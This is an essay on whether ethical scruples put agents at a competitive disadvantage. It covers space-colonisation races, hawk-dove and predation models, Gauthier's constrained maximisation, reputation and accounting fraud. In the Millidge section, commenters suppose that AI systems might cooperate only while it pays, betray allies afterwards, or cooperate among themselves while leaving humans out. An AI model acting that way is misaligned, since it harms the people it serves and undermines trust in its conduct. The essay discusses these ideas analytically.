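Honesty might be only a slight disadvantage at the frontier. Hanson expects colonists at the leading edge to interact very little, so they would have few opportunities to lie or steal. Further back, seeds compete for leftover oases, and he expects fighting there and perhaps the equivalent of parasites and predators. Honesty could also be a disadvantage before the race begins, when groups on the home planet are competing to launch the first probes.

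Refusing to cause harm could put a civilization at a disadvantage even at the leading edge. Hanson's colonists may send out very large numbers of seeds, some of which may contain minds, and on average only one seed survives to settle a new oasis. A civilization that won't send minds to near-certain destruction has to use unconscious control software instead. It loses nothing if that software works equally well, but if the software makes the probes one part in a million slower and the rival can pass through, the civilization loses almost everything. Refusing to settle planets that already have life would probably do less damage. As long as other stars are nearby, probes can use those and lose little or no speed, so the civilization gives up only the fixed proportion of resources on the planets with life.

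Jim Buhler has argued that concern about suffering is much harder to postpone than a wish for happiness. He starts from the selection thesis that the civilizations that end up with the most space will tend to have values that favour expansion. He then compares people who value pleasure and want to avoid suffering with people who value only pleasure. If unrestrained expansion causes suffering, only the first group has a reason to slow down and look for gentler methods.

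Buhler thinks Shulman's strategy works better for the second group. The first group needs to do some things before or during expansion, such as preparing for conflicts with other civilizations and finding out whether the software that will run its colonies can suffer. It also has more to fear from corrupted instructions, because a small error in a plan to create vast numbers of happy minds might produce miserable ones. Buhler adds that people in the first group may mind the suffering they cause more than the suffering they fail to prevent. This attitude is the closest to a scruple. Someone who minded both equally could accept some suffering during the race to prevent more later.

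One reply to Buhler draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it is tolerant and open to criticism. Such a society should make moral progress too, so the most successful settlers might care about suffering. This is a good point about a civilization that is still learning, but it is much weaker in Hanson's model, where technology has stopped improving before the period he describes.

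Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong his effect is and doesn't estimate its size. The geometry suggests that the timing of the extra care matters more than the amount. Suppose both sides travel at nearly the speed of light from homes 10 light-years apart, and the careful side spends one extra year thinking before it launches. It loses some directions of travel for good, but the rival never gains on it again. Its share of the distant universe is

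$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{L}{D}\right),$$

where $L$ is the distance the rival covers during the delay. One year leaves 45 per cent and five years leave 25. After ten years, the rival arrives before the careful side has set off. Short of that, thinking before the launch is a one-off cost.

Thinking at every stop slows the careful side down. If probes stop every 10 light-years, one extra second per stop reduces their speed by about three parts in a billion. That reduction cuts the careful side's share to about 0.4 per cent if the rival can pass through its territory. If the rival has to go around, the careful side still gets about 31 per cent even when it spends a whole day at each stop. Longer hops also help. A probe that crosses a million light-years at a time could spend a little over a day at each stop and be slowed no more than one that spends a second every 10 light-years.

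Careful settlers therefore have a strong reason to work out their rules before they launch. A finished rule such as "never settle a planet with life on it" adds about as little to what a probe must carry as the instruction to create happy lives. Unforeseen cases would still cause delays, and following a rule can put settlers at a disadvantage even if the rule is easy to store.

### Rivals that value only expansion

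Most competitors want resources for some further purpose. An AI that wants paperclips would prefer not to burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, because then it couldn't turn the burned galaxy into paperclips. The Eudaimonians could agree with it that both sides should expand more slowly. Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival that values expansion itself. Such a rival might burn a galaxy without regret for a 1 per cent gain in speed, so the Eudaimonians would have no bargain to offer it. Similarly, a rival that likes building weapons has no wish to end an arms race.

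The Eudaimonians can match the Locusts' burning, but at some point they would have too little left to make anyone happy. If they stop there and the Locusts continue, the Locusts gain a speed advantage that the Eudaimonians can't match without defeating their own purpose. Suppose that advantage is 1 per cent and the two sides started 2.5 million light-years apart, roughly the distance from our galaxy to Andromeda. If the Locusts can pass through, the Eudaimonians keep a ball about 125 million light-years in radius. Most of what the Eudaimonians could have used is gone, though they may still own a large part of the usable resources that remain, because the Locusts have burned so much of what they reached.

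Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics that would determine how large such advantages are. He suspects that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop values like these from becoming powerful, and he finds that control frightening too.

### Holding on to what one has settled

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought he was too pessimistic, and put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80 per cent and the expected loss from doing nothing about Locusts at about 20 per cent of the future's value. Things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can be fairly safe by devoting a small fraction of their resources to defence. The commenter admitted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. These figures are one person's judgement, and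 others in the discussion asked for the reasoning behind them.

*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay by Beren Millidge that contains some of that reasoning. Large installations at home can help launch invading ships, but the ships have to carry their own fuel for braking when they arrive, and accelerating that fuel takes more fuel. If a ship that uses only rockets needs 10 tonnes at launch for every tonne it brings to full speed, it needs 100 tonnes for every tonne it also brings to a halt, because the ratios for speeding up and slowing down multiply.

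Millidge also considers long-range weapons. A laser beam can't change course, so over millions of years of travel it will miss anything that moves unpredictably. A fast projectile can steer, but the light from its launch arrives first, so the defenders can see it coming and only need to push it slightly off course. Hanson is less sure about destruction than about conquest, and allows that weapons able to wreck a distant oasis might be within an attacker's means.

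If defence is easy, only the race for unclaimed territory matters. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the owners of star systems could then, in principle, keep the starting distribution indefinitely, apart from later trades and gifts. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could each stop competitive pressures from deciding the future, along with a world government and strong multilateral coordination. With easy defence, the growth gap falls to zero once every reachable galaxy has an owner. The Eudaimonians don't recover what they lost in the race, but their losses stop growing and they can start creating happy lives.

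If attack is easy, that moment may never come, because they must keep spending on weapons for as long as anyone might invade. Shulman's premise that space is finite guarantees only that the unclaimed galaxies run out, so his argument also needs a premise about defence. When a commenter raised this, he replied that the distances are very large, and that a civilization under threat could at least use up its resources quickly instead of spreading them over trillions of years.

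However, territory that is easy to defend doesn't protect its owner from threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals on her own territory, where Bob's defences can't stop her, unless he hands over some of his resources. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Bob could refuse to pay, which would give Alice less reason to threaten him, but he would then have to accept the harm if she went ahead. If he pays and she can repeat the threat every year, he faces a compounding cost even after the race for territory is over.

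## Does exploitation keep paying as it spreads?

In most of the examples so far, the growth gap stays the same however many agents exploit others. In practice it may change, because people who live by theft or aggression need victims, and they meet each other more often as they multiply. As burglary spreads, for example, burglars find more locked doors and less to steal. This is called frequency dependence, which means that the payoff from a behavior depends on how many others adopt it. A gap measured while exploiters are rare may therefore be too high or too low once they are common.

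### Hawks and doves

Fights between animals of the same species rarely cause serious injury, and biologists often explained this as restraint for the good of the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that limited fighting also benefits the individual animal.

The textbook version of their approach has two kinds of agent, who meet in pairs and compete for a prize. Hawks always fight. Doves share the prize with other doves and give way to hawks. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

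| Average payoff | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| To a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| To a dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction $h$ of the population are hawks, a hawk averages $2-3h$ and a dove $1-h$, a gap of $1-2h$. When hawks are rare, they do better than doves by almost 1, but the gap falls to zero when they reach half the population, and beyond that doves do better. The population therefore settles at half hawks and half doves. Carr (2025) explains in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that the hawks' stable share is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, whenever that loss exceeds the value of the prize.

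Suppose each unit of payoff adds a percentage point to an agent's annual growth, and hawks start with 1 per cent of all resources. The hawks at first grow 0.98 percentage points a year faster than the doves. This gap shrinks as the hawks' share grows, so the doves still hold about 52 per cent of resources after 1,000 years. They would hold about 0.5 per cent if the gap stayed constant. The doves' cost is therefore one-off in the long run, but large. They lose almost half of all resources to the hawks, and the average payoff across all agents falls from 1 to 0.5.

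This protection depends on fights being harmful enough. If an injury lowers a hawk's payoff by 1 instead of 4, two hawks who meet expect 0.5 each, and a hawk does better than a dove even when everyone else is a hawk. The doves then die out, although a population of hawks earns only half as much as a population of doves would.

Unequal strength has a similar effect. At the original injury cost of 4, a hawk strong enough to win more than two fights in three gains on average from fighting other hawks, so it has no reason to stop fighting as hawks become common.

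Doves also fare badly if the aggressors can recognise and spare each other. If aggressors take the whole prize from doves but share it among themselves, an aggressor averages $2-h$ against a dove's $1-h$, where $h$ is the aggressors' share of the population. The gap is 1 however many aggressors there are, so the doves' disadvantage compounds. In the standard game, hawks do worse as they spread because they injure each other, which an organised gang may avoid.

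However, the doves in this game won't defend themselves, which is a stricter scruple than most people have. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the stable strategy is to fight in a limited way but escalate if the opponent does. Suppose retaliators share with peaceful agents and fight back against hawks. In a population of hawks and retaliators, a hawk expects −1 from every meeting, while a retaliator expects −1 from hawks and 1 from its own kind. Retaliators therefore do better in any mix, so a scruple that forbids only starting fights puts them at no disadvantage here.

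Doves do as well as retaliators while there are no hawks, so they can become common by chance. Once they exceed two-thirds of the population, a newly arrived hawk does better than the residents. Complete pacifists can therefore live safely among people who are willing to fight back, as long as the pacifists don't exceed that share.

Even agents with no scruples may end up respecting property. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, describes contests over territory in which the animal that arrived first keeps it without a fight. This convention can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that an animal that breaks it does worse than those that keep it. With a prize worth 2 and an injury that subtracts 4, animals that defend their own territory and yield on others' average 1 against each other. A hawk, which fights whether or not it is the owner, averages only 0.5 among them, because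 it wins unopposed as the owner but risks injury as the latecomer. Where such a convention holds, a scruple against theft is no competitive disadvantage, because rivals without the scruple don't steal either.

### Predation that feeds on itself

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?*, describe a case in which exploitation becomes more attractive as it spreads. They asked why countries with insecure property sometimes fail to grow at all. They use "rent-seeking" to mean any redistributive activity that uses up resources, including theft and extortion as well as lobbying for favours. Predation lowers the return to honest production, which gives more people a reason to become predators.

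Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2003), in *Destructive Creativity*, set out a simple version of the model. Each entrepreneur either runs a business or extorts money from one. Suppose a business earns a profit of 50 and has to hand over 30 if an extortionist approaches it. Each extortionist can approach one business at a time, and if several approach the same one, only the first gets paid.

| Extortionists, as a share of entrepreneurs | Income from business | Income from extortion |
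|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50 | 30 |
| 40% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 7.5 |

When extortionists are rare, honest business pays better and they return to it. Once extortionists exceed 40 per cent, businesses pay out so often that extortion earns more than honest work, and more people take it up. Their numbers stop growing at 60 per cent, because by then there are too many extortionists for the businesses that remain. Mehlum and colleagues call this a predation trap. Production has fallen to 40 per cent of its potential, and everyone earns 20 instead of 50.

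The trap appears only if extortion takes more than half of a business's profit, because at half or less, crime never pays better than business. If extortionists learn to take 40 instead of 30, everyone ends up worse off, including the extortionists. The economy then falls into the trap once they make up 20 per cent of entrepreneurs, and their share settles at 80 per cent, with everyone earning 10.

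Entrepreneurs in this model change occupation freely, whereas a scrupulous one would never turn to extortion. But the shares settle at the same points if nobody switches and whichever side earns more grows faster. Honest businesses would then become much poorer and shrink to 40 per cent of the total, but their share would stay there because in the trap they earn exactly as much as the extortionists.

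Crowding among predators limits them only if they have no other income. A warlord with a diamond mine, for example, can survive even if every honest business around him fails. Mehlum and colleagues point out that some of the most predatory societies live partly on natural resources, foreign aid, or drug and weapons smuggling.

Some evidence links stagnation with theft. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2004), in *Crime Induced Poverty Traps*, compared economic growth with the change in robbery in 39 countries from 1986 to 1994, and found that robbery tended to rise where growth was weak and fall where it was strong. But the worst performers included Russia, Ukraine and three other former Soviet republics that had just gone through drastic reforms, and that upheaval could have caused both the slump and the robberies.

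In their own model, crime first rises with industrial employment because there is more to steal. Later, labour becomes scarce and wages rise until theft is no longer worth it. They see a parallel in nineteenth-century England, where crime rose in the first half of the century and fell in the second. The growth gap can therefore close because honest work pays better, even if theft is as easy as before.

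### Competition within groups and between them

An economy stuck in a predation trap may fall behind its neighbours, even though honest and predatory people do equally well inside it. So exploiters can become a larger share of every group while cooperators become a larger share of the whole population.

Take two groups of 100 members, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Cooperators benefit everyone in their group at a small cost to themselves, and exploiters accept the benefit without contributing. If $p$ is the cooperators' share of a group, each round multiplies the number of exploiters by $1+2p$ and the number of cooperators by $0.8+2p$. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

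In the first group, the 80 cooperators become 192 and the 20 exploiters become 52, so the cooperators' share falls from 80 to 78.7 per cent. In the second, the 20 cooperators become 24 and the 80 exploiters become 112, so the cooperators' share falls from 20 to 17.6 per cent. But their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 56.8 per cent (216 of 380), because the first group, where cooperators are common, grows to 244 members while the second grows to only 136.

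If the groups stay separate and the rounds continue, the gain reverses:

| Rounds | Cooperators in the first group | Cooperators in the second group | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 9.8% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 4.0% | 63.0% |
| 16 | 48.8% | 1.2% | 48.8% |
| 30 | 12.7% | under 0.1% | 12.7% |

Cooperators do well in the early rounds because they mostly live with other cooperators. At the start, the average cooperator lives in a group where 68 per cent of members cooperate, and the average exploiter in one where 32 per cent do. Cooperating lowers a member's own growth by 0.2 per round, while each additional percentage point of cooperators in a group adds 0.02 to the growth of everyone in it. Cooperators therefore outgrow exploiters overall as long as this difference in group membership is more than 10 points. After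 five rounds, most exploiters also live in the first group, and the difference has dropped below 10 points. Eventually the first group makes up nearly the whole population, so its faster growth no longer raises the overall share of cooperators, and its own exploiters take over. Cooperators fall below 1 per cent of the population after 44 rounds.

Cooperators last only if something keeps the groups different. Exclusion works well in this example. If the first group expels 4 of its 52 exploiters after the first round, cooperators again make up 80 per cent of it, and expelling about one exploiter in thirteen each round keeps them at that share. But members must know who the exploiters are, which is much harder when exploiters hide what they do.

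When a small group splits, chance may leave one half with very few exploiters, and that half then grows faster. The halves of a large group are usually similar, so splitting does less to limit exploitation.

Re-forming the groups helps only if it brings cooperators together. If everyone mixed and then divided at random into new groups of 100, the groups would be nearly identical and cooperators would decline in all of them. Random groups of fewer than ten would favour cooperators here, but only because each member would then get back more from its own contribution than it gave up.

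None of this shows that competition between groups rewards scruples towards outsiders. A band of robbers may share its loot fairly, punish its own cheats and grow rich by robbing everyone else. If groups lose little by robbing others, the most successful group may be one whose members cooperate with each other but have no scruples about strangers.

### When competition favours recognisable values

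Millidge (2025) makes the strongest claim that competition and good values can go together. In a talk about a future with many competing AI systems, he argued that competition need not leave only agents that maximise their own power. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species does very well, others evolve to counter it, and its advantage shrinks.

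The plankton example supports the idea that competition preserves variety, but Millidge needs to show that it preserves scruples, and a population can contain many kinds of aggression without any scruples. His argument about cooperation is more relevant. People who form a group can defeat isolated individuals, and a group lasts only if it can deal with members who cheat. Millidge thinks that friendship, anger at cheats, and ideas such as honour and justice developed partly because they helped people form groups and deal with cheats. AI systems under similar pressure might develop similar values.

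For this to happen, Millidge says, agents must have roughly equal power, be able to benefit from trade, remember how others behaved, and communicate well enough to form coalitions. The example of the hawks who win two fights in three shows why power matters, although he points out that an agent stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others together. He also worries about what he calls mind cancer. If many AI systems merged into one large mind, some parts might begin to reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body. This is again the problem of exploiters within a group, and the merged mind would need some way to exclude them.

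Another of Millidge's conditions is that agents can't calculate everything. He regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts, because theft usually provokes retaliation and working out the exceptions takes too much effort. An agent clever enough to identify the exceptions easily wouldn't need the rule.

The strongest objection, raised by commenters on the Millidge talk, is that his account explains cooperative behaviour but not why anyone would care about cooperation for its own sake. They argued that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will betray its allies as soon as the benefit ends, and that this takes no great intelligence, since people revise their habits all the time. One commenter thought that humans' tendency to cooperate even against their interests works while humans are the only players, but would collapse once flexible, selfish and fast-copying competitors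 arrived. Another pointed to how humans have treated other species, which never had equal power. Someone defending the talk conceded in reply that competition does not always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out.

The objection is serious because a careful exploiter avoids most of the limits that frequency dependence imposes. Suppose that in the two-group example, some agents cooperate nine times in ten and exploit only when nobody can catch them. They save a tenth of the cost of cooperating, which raises their multiplier by 0.02 per round. Excluding known exploiters doesn't affect them, and they don't run out of victims, because they contribute almost as much as everyone else. If they start as half of a single group, they make up 99 per cent of it after about 600 rounds.

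Even so, a group of only careful exploiters multiplies by 2.62 per round, while a group of only cooperators multiplies by 2.8. Reliable cooperators would outgrow the exploiters if they could recognize imitators and keep them out.

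## Do trust and reputation repay the cost?

Cooperators can keep imitators out only if they can tell who is reliable. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that people can tell well enough for honesty to be an advantage. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that people who keep agreements even when they could gain by breaking them can join projects that are closed to others. If he is right, an unconstrained rival loses growth through mistrust (the term $T$ in the growth gap) and may lose more than it gains by cheating.

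### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if that is its most profitable option. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with anyone it expects to keep them too, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. An honest trader is stricter than a constrained maximiser, since she won't lie even to a liar. But she can refuse to deal with liars, which is usually enough to avoid being cheated.

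*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) sets out the simplest version of the argument. Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Cooperating is worth $c$ to each partner, and failing to cooperate is worth a smaller amount, $d$. A straightforward maximiser always gets $d$, because nobody will cooperate with it. If a fraction $r$ of the population is constrained, a constrained agent gets $c$ from those and $d$ from the rest, so it averages $rc+(1-r)d$. This is more than $d$ whenever $r$ is above zero.

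Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier also considers agents who are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but make mistakes. An agent gets 1 for exploiting a partner, $u''$ when both cooperate, $u'$ when neither does and 0 for being exploited. Two constrained agents recognise each other with probability $p$. A constrained agent fails to recognise an unconstrained one, and is exploited, with probability $q$.

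Everyone gets at least $u'$ unless someone exploits them. A constrained agent gains $u''-u'$ when it meets another and they recognise each other, and loses $u'$ when an unconstrained agent takes it in. An unconstrained agent gains $1-u'$ when it takes in a constrained one. Their average payoffs are therefore

$$\text{constrained: } u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)qu'$$

$$\text{unconstrained: } u' + rq(1-u')$$

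The first is larger than the second if

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}.$$

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the risk of being exploited, and it grows quickly as constrained agents become rare. With $u'=1/3$ and $u''=2/3$, the right-hand side simplifies to $1+1/r$.

| Constrained share of the population | Constraint pays if $p/q$ exceeds |
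|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

The same scruple can therefore grow or shrink depending on how common it is at the start. If $p$ is 80 per cent and $q$ is 10 per cent, a ratio of 8, constrained agents do better than unconstrained ones only if more than one agent in seven is constrained. If each unit of payoff adds a percentage point to annual growth, constrained agents who start with half of all resources hold about 75 per cent after 1,000 years. If they start with 10 per cent, their share falls to about 9 per cent over the same period and keeps falling.

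This assumes that agents meet at random, but traders can usually choose whom they deal with. If constrained agents are 10 per cent of the population but have half their dealings with each other, the required ratio falls from 11 to about 1.2. The constrained agents cooperate more often and meet fewer cheats, while the cheats meet fewer people they can exploit. Being able to leave a bad partner for a better one can therefore matter more to a scrupulous minority than judging character well.

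### Problems with the argument

One of several objections Mintoff discusses is that two constrained agents may fail to cooperate even if each can read the other perfectly. Each cooperates only if it expects the other to, so both may wait for the other to move first. Mintoff also discusses a solution by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which constrained agents look for a different trait, such as a readiness to return cooperation when the other side has moved first. Commerce often works this way. One trader delivers the goods before being paid, and needs to judge only whether the other pays its debts.

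Another objection is that Gauthier treats other people's dispositions as fixed while one agent chooses its own. If the others are choosing too, each choice depends on the rest, and $r$ can no longer be taken as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model and concludes that the argument may hold only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that any rational person should accept constraint. It matters less here, because scrupulous and unscrupulous agents mostly compete with their characters already settled.

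For similar reasons, one of Carlsmith's objections matters less for competition than for moral philosophy. He doubts that it is always rational to act on a disposition worth acquiring. Suppose an eccentric offers someone a fortune to take on, for four hours, a disposition to tear out some hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" Taking the money may be sensible, but it doesn't follow that tearing out the hair is sensible once the money has been paid. Competition depends only on whether agents with the disposition end up with more, as they do in this case.

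Carlsmith also objects that Gauthier's argument rewards *seeming* constrained. An unconstrained agent that can pass as honest gets both the benefits of trust and the gains from cheating. In the formula, better acting raises $q$. If $q$ rises from 10 to 40 per cent while $p$ stays at 80, the ratio falls to 2, and constraint is no longer advantageous, whatever share of the population is constrained. It also follows that people who are easy to fool get less protection than those who are good at spotting liars, and that a skilled enough liar may have no reason to be honest with anybody.

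The second is that nobody has to cooperate with people who have little to offer. Carlsmith imagines two men, Big and Little, who can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big is an egoist, he will do it, because cooperation would bring him only two. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. The same problem arises for animals and for people who don't exist yet, since neither can return a favour or refuse to trade.

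A scrupulous Big who spares Little loses a day, and Little can't compensate him. Other people might, if they would have taken the burning as a sign of how Big would treat them. But if Big is known to be cruel only to the weak, a strong partner has nothing to fear from him. Carlsmith still thinks something close to Gauthier's cooperation matters a great deal in practice and may help prevent wars, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect the weak from the strong or the naive from the devious.

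### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank offered an answer to the first of these objections in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel guilty about cheating stays honest even when nobody could find out, and so loses money on those occasions. But strong feelings also make people blush and change their voices, and they move some facial muscles that are hard to move at will. If others can read these signs, they will trust the person with work that nobody can supervise, and that trust may be worth more than the lost opportunities to cheat.

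On this account, a calculating agent can't easily copy the benefit, because the signs come with the feeling, which also prevents cheating. Frank and two colleagues tested part of the idea by having students talk for half an hour and then play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. The students predicted one another's choices better than chance, though they were often wrong. This is some evidence that $p$ is higher than $q$ between strangers who have just met, but it doesn't show that the ratio is 3 or 11. Practised swindlers may also be much harder to read than students.

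Frank also allows for the effort of checking. Suppose two honest partners in a joint project gain 4 each, an honest partner gains 0 with a cheat, and a careful check reduces the checker's gain by 1. Someone who checks deals only with honest people and gets 3. Someone who trusts everybody gets, on average, 4 multiplied by the honest share of the population, which is more than 3 once that share exceeds three-quarters. Beyond that point honest people stop checking and cheats do well again. If cheats earn less than 3 when honest people check, the population settles at about three-quarters honest, so cheats persist but don't drive out honest people.

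An unconstrained agent may also behave honestly if others can read its intentions. In *Translucent Players* (2016), players think that others may be able to see what they intend. Suppose that a partner who is ready to cooperate detects a plan to cheat with probability $\alpha$, and refuses if it does. With Gauthier's payoffs, a cheat then expects $(1-\alpha)+\alpha/3$, while cooperating brings 2/3. If $\alpha$ is above one-half, cooperating is better, so a purely selfish agent would cooperate and a scruple would neither help nor hurt its owner.

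### Reputation among strangers

When people deal with a company or with someone they have never met, they have no face to read, so they often rely on records of past behaviour. In what biologists call indirect reciprocity, A helps B, and C later helps A because C has heard about it. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this process in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998).

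Suppose helping costs the helper $c$ and is worth $b$ to the person helped. Helpers help everyone except those they know to have refused others. In a population made up of helpers, each helper gets $b-c$ on average. A newcomer who never helps gets $b$ whenever the other person doesn't know its record. If people know a partner's record with probability $k$, the newcomer gets $b(1-k)$. Helping pays if

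$$b-c > b(1-k), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k>\frac{c}{b}.$$

If a favour takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient, people need to know a partner's record more than a third of the time for reputation to make up for the giver's loss. The larger that loss is relative to the recipient's gain, the more widely records have to circulate.

The rule describes a population in which helping is already normal. When only a fraction $r$ are helpers, they waste help on refusers they don't know about. With the same payoffs, helping then pays only if

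$$r > \frac{c(1-k)}{k(b-c)}.$$

If helping costs the helper 1, is worth 3 to the recipient, and people know half of all records, helpers do better than cheats only once they are more than half the population. If people know 90 per cent of records, 6 per cent is enough. Better records can protect a small honest minority almost as well as a choice of partners can. The records also need to include the reasons for refusing help, because a helper who turns away a known cheat may look like a cheat to someone who hears only about the refusal.

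The damage that cheating does to a reputation also depends on how many people are habitual cheats. *When is Trust Robust?* (2024) models a society in which some people, called "scoundrels", always cheat, and the rest cheat only when the personal and social penalties are low enough. Onlookers can't tell the two apart, so their disapproval is proportional to the probability that a cheat is a scoundrel. If one person in five is a scoundrel and 5 per cent of the others cheat, that probability is 83 per cent. If only one person in a hundred is a scoundrel and the others cheat at the same rate, it falls to 17 per cent, and a cheat faces much less disapproval. A very honest society may therefore be fragile. When scoundrels are rare enough, a small group of newcomers used to cheating can tip a high-trust economy into low trust, and reversing the change takes a large group of trusting newcomers.

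Mistrust narrows the growth gap only if it falls more heavily on cheaters. If nobody can tell who cheats, it doesn't help the scrupulous. In this model, people choose how much to stake on a joint project before they know whether their partner will cheat. When cheating is common, they stake less with everyone, including honest partners. Everyone is poorer, but the unconstrained rival loses no more than the scrupulous agent does, so $T$ is zero.

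### What exposure costs a dishonest firm

Accounting fraud cases give a rough estimate of what losing its reputation costs a firm. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. When the truth came out, firms lost every dollar by which they had inflated their market value and, on average, another $3.08 for each of those dollars. Karpoff, Lee and Martin attribute 36 cents of this extra loss to legal penalties and $2.71 to damaged reputation, which reduces a firm's sales and raises what it pays for credit and contracts. In the terms of the growth gap, exposure made $T$ about seven and a half times as large as $P$.

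The reputational figure is the part of the fall in share price that the corrected accounts and legal penalties don't explain. It may therefore include the effect of other bad news that came out at the same time, such as signs that the managers were incompetent. Even if half of it has nothing to do with trust, the rest is still several times the legal loss.

These firms were all caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many are not. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, which made frauds that had begun earlier more likely to be detected. From this increase in detection, the paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about a tenth of large listed American firms commit securities fraud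 in any given year.

The two studies can be combined in a simple calculation, though neither was designed for it. Suppose a firm keeps the whole inflated dollar if the fraud goes undetected and loses the extra $3.08 if it is detected. Fraud then pays on average if the chance of detection is below about 25 per cent. At a one-third chance, the firm loses an average of about 36 cents for each dollar of inflation. If exposure brought only the legal penalties, fraud would pay at any chance of detection below about 74 per cent. On these figures, reputational losses change fraud from very profitable on average to slightly unprofitable.

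The margin is too small to be conclusive. Detected frauds are probably larger and cruder than undetected ones, so the average hidden fraud might do less damage to a firm's reputation if it came out. On the other hand, each dollar of inflation in the share price is rarely worth a full dollar to the firm. Some of the gain goes to managers who sell their shares or collect bonuses before anyone notices. A manager who plans to leave next year bears little of the firm's later loss, which may help explain why fraud remains common even if it loses the owners money on average.

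### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa traded across the Mediterranean. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. A merchant who sent goods abroad often had to trust an agent to sell them and send back the money, and the agent could easily lie about the price or keep the proceeds.

The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the Maghribi traders kept their agents honest by acting together. They hired agents from within the group, passed on news of cheating in their letters, and refused to employ a cheat until he had compensated his victim. In one case Greif describes, from around 1055, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with an agent in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzlement.

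An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that merchants act together. Suppose an agent works for ten merchants and earns 3 a year from each. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, each relationship is worth 30 to him if it lasts forever. One merchant sends goods that he could steal and sell for 100. Stealing them would lose him 30 if only that merchant dismissed him, but 300 if all ten did. Since he loses the cheated merchant's business either way, he does better by staying honest if the chance that the other nine find out and dismiss him is above about 26 per cent, the point at which his expected loss reaches 100.

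In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reexamined the evidence and challenged Greif's account. They argued that the Maghribi traders used courts to enforce contracts and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's cases shows a closed coalition collectively punishing cheats. Greif replied that they had misread both the letters and his argument.

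The dispute makes the Maghribi traders weak evidence that reputation is enough on its own. Merchants could have relied on both an agent's good name and the courts, and the two may have supported each other, since a court judgement could spread news of cheating. But if the courts were the main deterrent to cheating, honest agents owed their position mainly to $P$, and a trading network without courts might have had many more dishonest ones. Even on Greif's account, the group's pressure would have protected its own merchants much better than outsiders, who had no part in its correspondence and no jobs to withhold.

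### Which scruples reputation repays

Reputation best offsets the cost of scruples against cheating customers, suppliers, lenders and staff. These people deal with the same firm repeatedly, find out fairly often how it has treated them, and can take their business or labour elsewhere. For a firm that depends on repeat orders, refusing to sell faulty goods may have no long-run cost.

Trust and reputation do much less to offset the disadvantage of having scruples about hidden acts. Someone who secretly copies a competitor's designs, or dumps waste where nobody will trace it, keeps whatever trust they had. Frank's argument still applies to some extent, since a person who would never do such things may show it in other ways. But this is much less likely to work for a large organisation whose partners see only its products and accounts.

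Reputation may also fail to reward scruples about powerless victims, even when everyone knows what happened. A factory farm's customers may know how it treats its animals and still buy the meat because it is cheap. The animals aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Reputation can reward kindness to them only if enough buyers, workers or investors care about that kindness for its own sake, and only for as long as they keep caring.

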